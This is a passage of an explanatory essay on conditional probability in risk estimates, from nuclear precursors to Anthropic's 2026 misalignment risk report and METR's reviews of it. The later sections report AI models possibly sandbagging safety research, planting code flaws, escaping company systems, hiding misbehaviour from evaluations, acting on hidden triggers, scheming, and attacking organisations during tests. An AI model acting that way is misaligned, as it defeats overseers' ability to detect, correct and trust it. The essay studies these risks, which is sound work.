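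On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power, shut down automatically and started its emergency generators. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. That October, a relief valve at the same reactor failed to open, which raised the probability of core damage by 3 × 10⁻⁶ according to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025). A transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a higher conditional probability of core damage, 6 × 10⁻⁶, but did not count as a precursor. For initiating events, the NRC replaces its usual threshold with the plant's conditional probability of core damage after a lasting loss of its normal cooling systems, if that is higher. At Waterford, that probability is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

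The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A count of near misses would not show this difference.

None of these incidents damaged a core, so the probability of core damage given everything that happened is zero. The analysts therefore hold fixed what went wrong and assume that the systems that worked could have failed.

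The utility could score its ten clean feed losses in the same way, with 0.001 for each of the nine that blanked the screen and 0.08 for the one that left old readings. The average is about 0.009, far below the upper bound of 0.26 from counting alone. But the ten losses supply only the proportion of blank screens to old readings. The probabilities come from the tree, so the estimate is wrong if the relays fail more often than the tree assumes.

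### The multiple-stage fallacy

When an outcome has no precedent, people may have to rely on their own judgement to estimate the probability of most of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that this often makes the outcome seem far too unlikely, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

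Yudkowsky thinks that people estimating the probability of a later step fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. They rely on their current expectations, although the earlier steps would have shown those expectations to be wrong. They also omit other routes to the same outcome. Because people avoid extreme probabilities, someone who wants a low final estimate can get one by adding steps.

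Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be a strong campaigner, who passes each hurdle with probability 0.9, or a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.1. Before the race, the probability of passing any given hurdle is 0.5, but the probability of passing all six is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2, or about 27%. After four successes the candidate is almost certainly strong, so the probability of passing the fifth is about 0.9.

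The chain rule is correct, so the dispute is about how well people use it. One case that Yudkowsky calls especially bad is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people to revive them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's forecast is a single case, chosen because it failed, so it cannot show how often the method misleads.

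Listing many alternative routes can cause the opposite error, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. If an assessor gives each of ten independent routes to harm a probability of 5% when the true figure is 1%, the estimated probability of harm is about 40% instead of about 10%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a six-step chain to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

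| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Building ones that would not seek power against human wishes is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
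| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

The figures are now out of date, and Carlsmith had raised his own total to more than 10% by May 2022. But they are still a good test of the objection.

Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give the conclusion a probability near 1/2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares suggests also writing the case for survival as a chain. For example, if survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its probability is 22.5%.

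Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. He thinks some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. If a common cause connects the steps, he would make it a separate premise, such as "Trump is an effective campaigner". He also doubted that the routes his premises leave out account for anything near half the risk.

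If the number of steps determined the final estimate, merging steps should change it substantially. Carlsmith's three-step version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, but this is weak evidence against such an effect because he deliberately made the versions consistent. Soares's quick estimates gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a small change in the direction he had predicted.

Most of the 13-fold gap between the two totals has other causes. The two men disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems (the third premise) and whether people could contain a disaster that had already begun (the fifth). These two premises alone account for a factor of more than five.

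A failure of imagination is also most plausible at the fifth premise, because the assessor has to imagine that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, despite any earlier warnings. Carlsmith said in reply to Soares that he had been thinking of revising his 40% estimate for this premise, because worlds with that much damage and worlds where humanity loses power might overlap more than he had assumed. Doubling it to 80% would double his total to about 10%, still far below 69%.

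### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Researchers can also put conditional questions to many people. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked how likely it was that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

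| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with 1.25%, because the experts did not estimate the safeguards' effect under the virology-test condition.

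That condition had already been met. The institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team as of April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

Another approach is to build a chain of estimates from AI test results to an attack, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does using historical cases and expert judgement. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped attackers to plan, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This is similar to the fivefold increase the experts estimated, but the chain also relies on expert judgement, so the agreement is only mild support.

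A person who learns that a condition holds, and nothing else relevant, should adopt their earlier conditional estimate. The median expert's figure should therefore have risen from 0.3% to 1.5% after the o3 result. A later survey is weak evidence that people may not revise their estimates that much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3% from 77 people surveyed after o3 had passed the test. But the panel was different, and the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the comparison is inconclusive.

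Those 77 people also forecast the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with or without AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

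Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Both are steps on the path from better AI to an epidemic. No single correction for optimism or pessimism would have improved both forecasts.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

Forecasters commonly receive the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. For a conditional forecast, the organiser can calculate a score only if the condition occurs. If a forecaster believes that h is p but reports r, the expected penalty for doing so is

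q × (r − p)²

For the grid agent, q is 10⁻⁶. An engineer who believes that h is 0.01 but reports 0.9 would therefore expect a penalty of less than one millionth. An honest report still has the best expected score, but the advantage is so small that almost any other motive would outweigh it.

Even when the condition occurs, one outcome may be only weak evidence about the estimate. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. It would take about 250 epidemic-free years to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1.

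### Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, people trade called-off bets like de Finetti's, which are refunded if the condition doesn't occur. The price is an estimate of a conditional probability, so it doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone made the condition occur.

Suppose the utility is considering extra relays that would halve the risk of harm next year. Traders think there is a 20% chance that the utility's equipment has a serious fault. If there is a fault, the risk is 30% without the relays and 15% with them. If there isn't, the risk is 2% without the relays and 1% with them. The utility is about to inspect its equipment, and traders think there is a 90% chance it will install the relays if there is a fault and a 10% chance if there isn't.

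The market would then put the risk at about 11% if the utility installs the relays and 3% if it doesn't. The relays look dangerous because installing them is a sign of a fault. If the utility made its decision without regard to the inspection, the risk would be about 4% with the relays and 8% without them.

The utility could obtain these causal figures by committing to decide at random in some cases and to refund all trades in the others. The random decisions would then carry no information about the equipment. Similarly, if testers chose at random when to disconnect the feed, a market on harm would estimate P(H given do(S)). With either kind of condition, traders who expect a refund have little reason to research the question.

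The experts' figures for safeguards need the same caution, because a world in which governments require DNA screening may also be more careful in other ways. Unless the experts held everything else fixed, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may overstate what the safeguards would achieve on their own.

### What can be checked

An evaluator can check whether a person's answers are consistent without waiting for the condition to occur, using the same averaging formula applied earlier to claims about the two links. If someone puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the condition, they can consistently think the condition at most 20% likely, even if they think the risk is otherwise zero. This check has to use each person's own answers, because medians taken from different people need not be consistent with each other.

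The utility can also ask engineers to directly estimate the probability of harm given old readings, then compare it with the product of their estimates for the two steps. To test for the multiple-stage fallacy, it could ask one group to suppose that the agent has just given a dangerous order, and show another group a realistic incident log of the agent giving one. If the second group gives a much higher probability that the relays fail, the first group probably did not take the supposition seriously enough.

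Consistent answers can still all be wrong, so the utility also needs to compare forecasts with events. It can ask for many conditional forecasts about things that happen more often, such as a delayed reading or the loss of only the main link, and score those whose conditions occur. If forecasters are well calibrated, about 10% of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Checking small probabilities takes more cases. Among 300 forecasts of 1%, about three events should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated, and about nine if the true rate is 3%.

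Conditions that occur often tend to be milder and more familiar, so good calibration on them is only indirect evidence about a rare scenario. Subject expertise is not a substitute for good calibration. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the virologists' median forecast for novices with AI was 40% and the generalist forecasters' was 16%, while the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small and the difference may be due to chance, but it gives the utility a reason to check its own engineers' calibration. If relays fail in 30% of the staged tests where an engineer gave them a 10% chance of failing, the utility should also question that engineer's estimate for a real storm.

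## Anthropic's 2026 misalignment risk report and its review

In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its own AI models would deliberately help cause a catastrophe. The rating depends on a chain of conditional judgements, several of which concern kinds of misbehaviour that no one has seen. Anthropic's Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its most capable models at that time were Mythos 5 (the model in the UK AISI incident) and "Model 2", which it uses only internally.

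The threat is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, and so makes serious harm more likely later. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways that Anthropic considered, including holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in code, escaping from the company's computers and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic no longer counts honest mistakes. Its February report included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", so the two reports do not rate exactly the same risk.

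### Known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a given context, so a model can be misaligned in one situation and behave well in all others. In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, a computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Second, it influences the model's output or plausibly could, though the output can look harmless.

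The report then sorts misalignment in three ways:

- It is known if Anthropic has reason to think that misalignment of that form and size probably exists, and unknown otherwise.
- It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to have plausibly missed them.
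- It is severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

The grid agent's misalignment would be pervasive if it hid its mistakes from the operators in all conditions, and context-dependent if it hid them only when both links had failed. Ten million ordinary runs might never reveal the context-dependent kind.

Under the first definition, there can never be a record of unknown misalignment, because it becomes known as soon as someone finds good evidence of it. Any claim about what would happen if a model had unknown misalignment is therefore conditional on something no one has observed.

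### Three factors for each kind

Anthropic divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment, through the eight pathways, into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

risk = P(it exists) × (expected harm if it exists) × (fraction of that harm not mitigated)

The ratings are in words. The last column of the table shows whether anyone has observed the condition on which each rating depends.

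| Kind of misalignment | Factor | Rating and supporting claim | Condition observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists | High, from observed examples | No condition |
| Known | Harm if it exists | Low (Claim 2) | Yes |
| Known | Fraction not mitigated | Low (Claim 5) | Misalignment yes, catastrophic harm no |
| Unknown, pervasive | It exists | Very low (Claim 3) | No condition |
| Unknown, pervasive | Harm if it exists | Not rated | Never |
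| Unknown, pervasive | Fraction not mitigated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) | Never |
| Unknown, context-dependent | It exists, and harm if it does | Low for both together (Claim 4) | Never |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Fraction not mitigated | Low (Claim 5) | Never |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it is useful, because no one can measure the factors. The third factor is especially easy to misjudge because it is a fraction of the harm, not of the cases. Suppose there are ten equally likely forms of misalignment. The safeguards stop nine that would each cause 1 unit of harm, but miss the tenth, which would cause 91. They stop 90% of the forms, but 91% of the expected harm remains.

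Claim 5 has its own chain of steps for harm that the company could still reverse. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times, that staff would probably notice at least one attempt, and that they would then probably prevent the harm. If each of ten attempts had an independent 20% chance of being noticed, staff would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one. But if half of all harmful plans were of a kind that staff could not recognise, that chance could not exceed 50%, however many attempts there were. Mowshowitz raises the related concern that dangerous misalignment might look the same as the milder misbehaviour that the company already sees and tolerates.

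Claim 6 is the weakest conditional claim in the table, as its wording ("somewhat likely to be mitigated") reflects. Mowshowitz rejects it, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, the company has failed to detect something that should have been easy to find, so it has probably failed to mitigate it as well.

Two further claims cover what the three parts leave out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that other pathways add little risk. It plays the same role as the "anything else" row in the grid agent's table. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designed its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so its success against them is a poor guide to its success against a pathway no one foresaw. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

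### When finding nothing is evidence

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose without leaving signs. If the models lack this ability, the company can treat the absence of evidence of misalignment as evidence that the models are not misaligned. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

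Bayes' theorem shows how much difference Claim 1 makes. Let m be the probability of misalignment before the investigation, and let d be the probability that the investigation would find it if it existed. If there are no false alarms, then

P(misaligned given nothing found) = m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m)

Suppose m is 5%. If detection was 90% likely, finding nothing lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. If detection was 10% likely, finding nothing lowers it to about 4.5%. Both investigators would report finding nothing, so a reader who isn't told d cannot tell which figure applies.

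Repeating a weak investigation helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. It would take 22 independent investigations, each with a 10% chance of detection, to match one with a 90% chance. If a model could hide from all 22 in the same way, their combined chance of detection would be little higher than 10%.

The same problem affects Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, its analysis of the training process, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations for misaligned behaviour. It considers each line enough only for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one. If the first line left the probability at 20% and each of the other three independently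 cut the odds to a third, the probability would fall to about 0.9%. But if those three all depended on misalignment being visible when it occurs, and would all fail together, they might be worth only one such cut, leaving 7.7%.

Doubt about Claim 1 also affects more than one factor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, whether or not it is misaligned. If it is misaligned, the chance of detecting this is 10% with those capabilities and 90% without them. Finding no misalignment lowers its probability from the prior of 5% to about 0.9%. But if the model is misaligned despite the clean result, the chance that it has covert capabilities rises from 10% to 50%, because a misaligned model with them is nine times as likely to escape detection.

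Those capabilities would probably make the harm harder to stop as well. Suppose 10% of the harm gets past the safeguards without covert capabilities, and 80% with them. The average over the remaining cases is 45%. Multiplying this by 0.9% gives about 0.4%, compared with 0.05% for an assessor who is certain of Claim 1. A 10% doubt about Claim 1 therefore raises the result about eightfold. An assessor who rated each factor separately could easily miss this, because the chain rule requires the last factor to be conditional on the earlier ones, including that no one found anything.

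### How good is the evidence for Claim 1?

Anthropic's evidence is that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Evidence from the models' internal signals reassures him somewhat.

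He also asks whether Anthropic would notice misconduct, given that it had not noticed its models attacking real organisations during tests. Anthropic has since found four such incidents, none of which it detected promptly, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of detecting one promptly is 53%. A d of 53% would lower a 5% prior only to 2.4%. The comparison is rough because the incidents are not independent and the company's later searches were much more thorough. The incidents do show that d can be low even when a model makes no effort to hide.

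### Contexts that testing never produced

Detecting context-dependent misalignment requires tests that produce the context and evaluators who recognise the misbehaviour. Suppose there is a 5% prior probability that a model misbehaves only in a context that arises in one test run in a million, and that evaluators would always recognise the misbehaviour. After 100,000 runs, there is only about a 10% chance that the context has arisen, so finding no misbehaviour lowers the probability only to 4.5%. Finding none after three million runs would lower it to about 0.3%.

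Claim 1 does not help with the 4.5%. A model with no ability to hide anything would also pass the 100,000 runs, because it would have nothing to hide. The assessor needs a separate argument that the tests covered the relevant contexts.

Such contexts can be hard to guess. Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans on conditional misalignment, in which a model passes standard safety evaluations but still misbehaves in response to triggers that the evaluators do not know to test. In one example, the trigger involves mentions of the sea. An evaluator who suspected this could write a hundred prompts about the sea in a day, but might otherwise write thousands of prompts without mentioning it.

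Mowshowitz gives two more worrying examples of such a context: the model is confident that it is not in training or an evaluation, or it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. In the first case, further test runs would be useless unless the model believed they were real. A model that misbehaved whenever it was sure its work was real could also do so every day in actual use, yet its misalignment would count as context-dependent because the tests had missed it. The term therefore covers misbehaviour that is rare in training and testing, even if it is common after deployment.

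Anthropic states Claim 4 with less confidence than Claim 3. Most of its support has the same form as Claim 3's, but each part is weaker because behaviour that appears in fewer situations leaves less evidence. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. This is a reason to think the harm would be small even if the misalignment existed, and it does not depend on having tested the right context. However, the argument is open to the multiple-stage fallacy if the assessor judges each step separately.

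Mowshowitz finds the support for Claim 4 weak and based mostly on the company's experience, although he thinks the claim is probably true for catastrophic harm.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". That report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and based the rating on four claims: that dangerous goals were unlikely to arise from Anthropic's training methods, that its alignment assessment had found none, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that kind of assessment, and that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

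The August rating is "low", one step higher than before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its claims still implied a very low risk, but chose the higher rating as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased. The change therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether the safety argument is sound. One source of doubt was an incident at OpenAI that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made Anthropic less confident that such serious misalignment would arise only in models deliberately trained to have it.

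Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that the report's own Claim 8 requires it. That claim rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its sources.

Besides evaluation awareness, Anthropic lists three limitations, each of which threatens a particular part of the argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, which would undermine Claim 1 and everything that relies on it.
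- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the inference from earlier models to new ones.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, which would raise both of the factors covered by Claim 4.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which made the same four claims as the February report, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The third claim, the forerunner of Claim 1, was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gives its position on this claim as "Uncertain". METR agreed or mostly agreed with the other three.

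METR had two main objections. The first was that the alignment assessment might be unreliable, because the model could have recognised the tests and because outside testing had found some clearly misaligned behaviour, such as cheating. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, and its evidence about how well the model could hide misconduct did not come from a model trained to hide it as well as possible. METR also doubted that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave much assurance about Opus 4.6, because the two differed significantly in scale and training.

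METR also made the smaller criticism that Anthropic never said how often a model with dangerous goals should be expected to misbehave in the tests. The Bayes calculation depends heavily on this figure, because without it no one can work out d, the chance that the tests detect such a model. Running 300 tests gives a 95% chance of detecting a model that misbehaves in 1 test in 100, but only a 3% chance of detecting one that misbehaves in 1 in 10,000.

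METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. Public use covers far more situations than any test, and most of them are real. A few weeks of heavy use without incident would be strong evidence against misbehaviour that appears in one conversation in a million.

Public use is much weaker evidence about several of the eight pathways. A member of the public can't give the model a chance to sabotage Anthropic's safety research or poison the training data of its next model. In August, Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from external use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Weeks of public use contain many runs but perhaps no instances of the scenarios that matter most.

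The record was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January testing incident that Anthropic discovered only in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use remains correct because the incident happened in a test, but the late discovery shows that "no major incidents" meant only that nobody had noticed one.

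### METR's review of the August report

On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on its success in training the models to behave well.

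This reason supports only one of the three factors. If a misaligned model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be at most 1 in 1,000 even if misalignment were certain and there were no safeguards. A reviewer can therefore agree that the total risk is low without being confident that the models are aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

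The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A rating of "low" is weak evidence if the methods would usually produce it whatever the actual risk. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the risk is too high to be called low. If Anthropic would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it wasn't, the report should lower that probability only to about 7.6%. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

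The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities fails as models improve. In February, Anthropic had said that a serious impact would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, though how likely would depend on the models' goals and on how well people supervised them. Once a misaligned model has, say, a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk depends mainly on the probability of misalignment and on the safeguards, and the reviewers found the evidence on both inadequate.

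Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, so they did not examine the underlying data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during that process.

METR had much more access when it separately reviewed the report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI could speed up technical progress to a dangerous degree. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because this review concerned a different threat, it does not test the report's claims about misalignment.

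*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the difficulty extends beyond one company. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk, even over a period of months.

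### How much depends on the prior

The 5% in the Bayes calculation was an assumption. The table shows the probability of misalignment after an investigation that found nothing, for other priors and detection probabilities.

| Probability before the investigation | 90% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
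| 25% | 3.2% | 14% | 23% |

Even with a 90% chance of detection, the result differs by a factor of about 30 between the lowest prior and the highest. No failure-free record can show which prior is right, because no one has a set of comparable AI systems in which to count the misaligned ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this point about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. He expects estimates of this risk to be highly sensitive to priors. He considers future AI systems that outperform top human experts, built by a developer that wants to keep the existential risk from its work below 0.25%. Even if the systems' design, their behaviour and experiments with deliberately misaligned models all gave favourable evidence, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to about 3%. The developer would then need further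 evidence or safeguards that reduced the risk by a factor of about 13.

Greenblatt doubts that safeguards alone would be enough. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that developers could not reduce risk even tenfold with safeguards designed to work against a scheming model while staying competitive. He also thinks that experts two to four times more optimistic than he is still couldn't confidently rule out scheming. Someone who started with a much lower prior could reach 0.25% with the same evidence, so two careful reviewers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the developer had met its limit.

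Greenblatt also distinguishes between a system being safe and anyone being able to show that it is. A system might have an 80% chance of posing no danger, yet its developer might have no way to find out whether it is dangerous. The July 2026 models were an easier case, because METR could call the risk low based on their limited capabilities, without relying on a low prior on misalignment.

For more capable models, a developer could at least publish, alongside each rating in words, the prior it started from, the chance that its investigation would have found the problem, and its reasons for both. A regulator who thought 25% a fairer prior than 5% could then redo the calculation. With a 90% chance of detection, the probability that the problem exists after an investigation finds nothing would rise from 0.5% to 3.2%.
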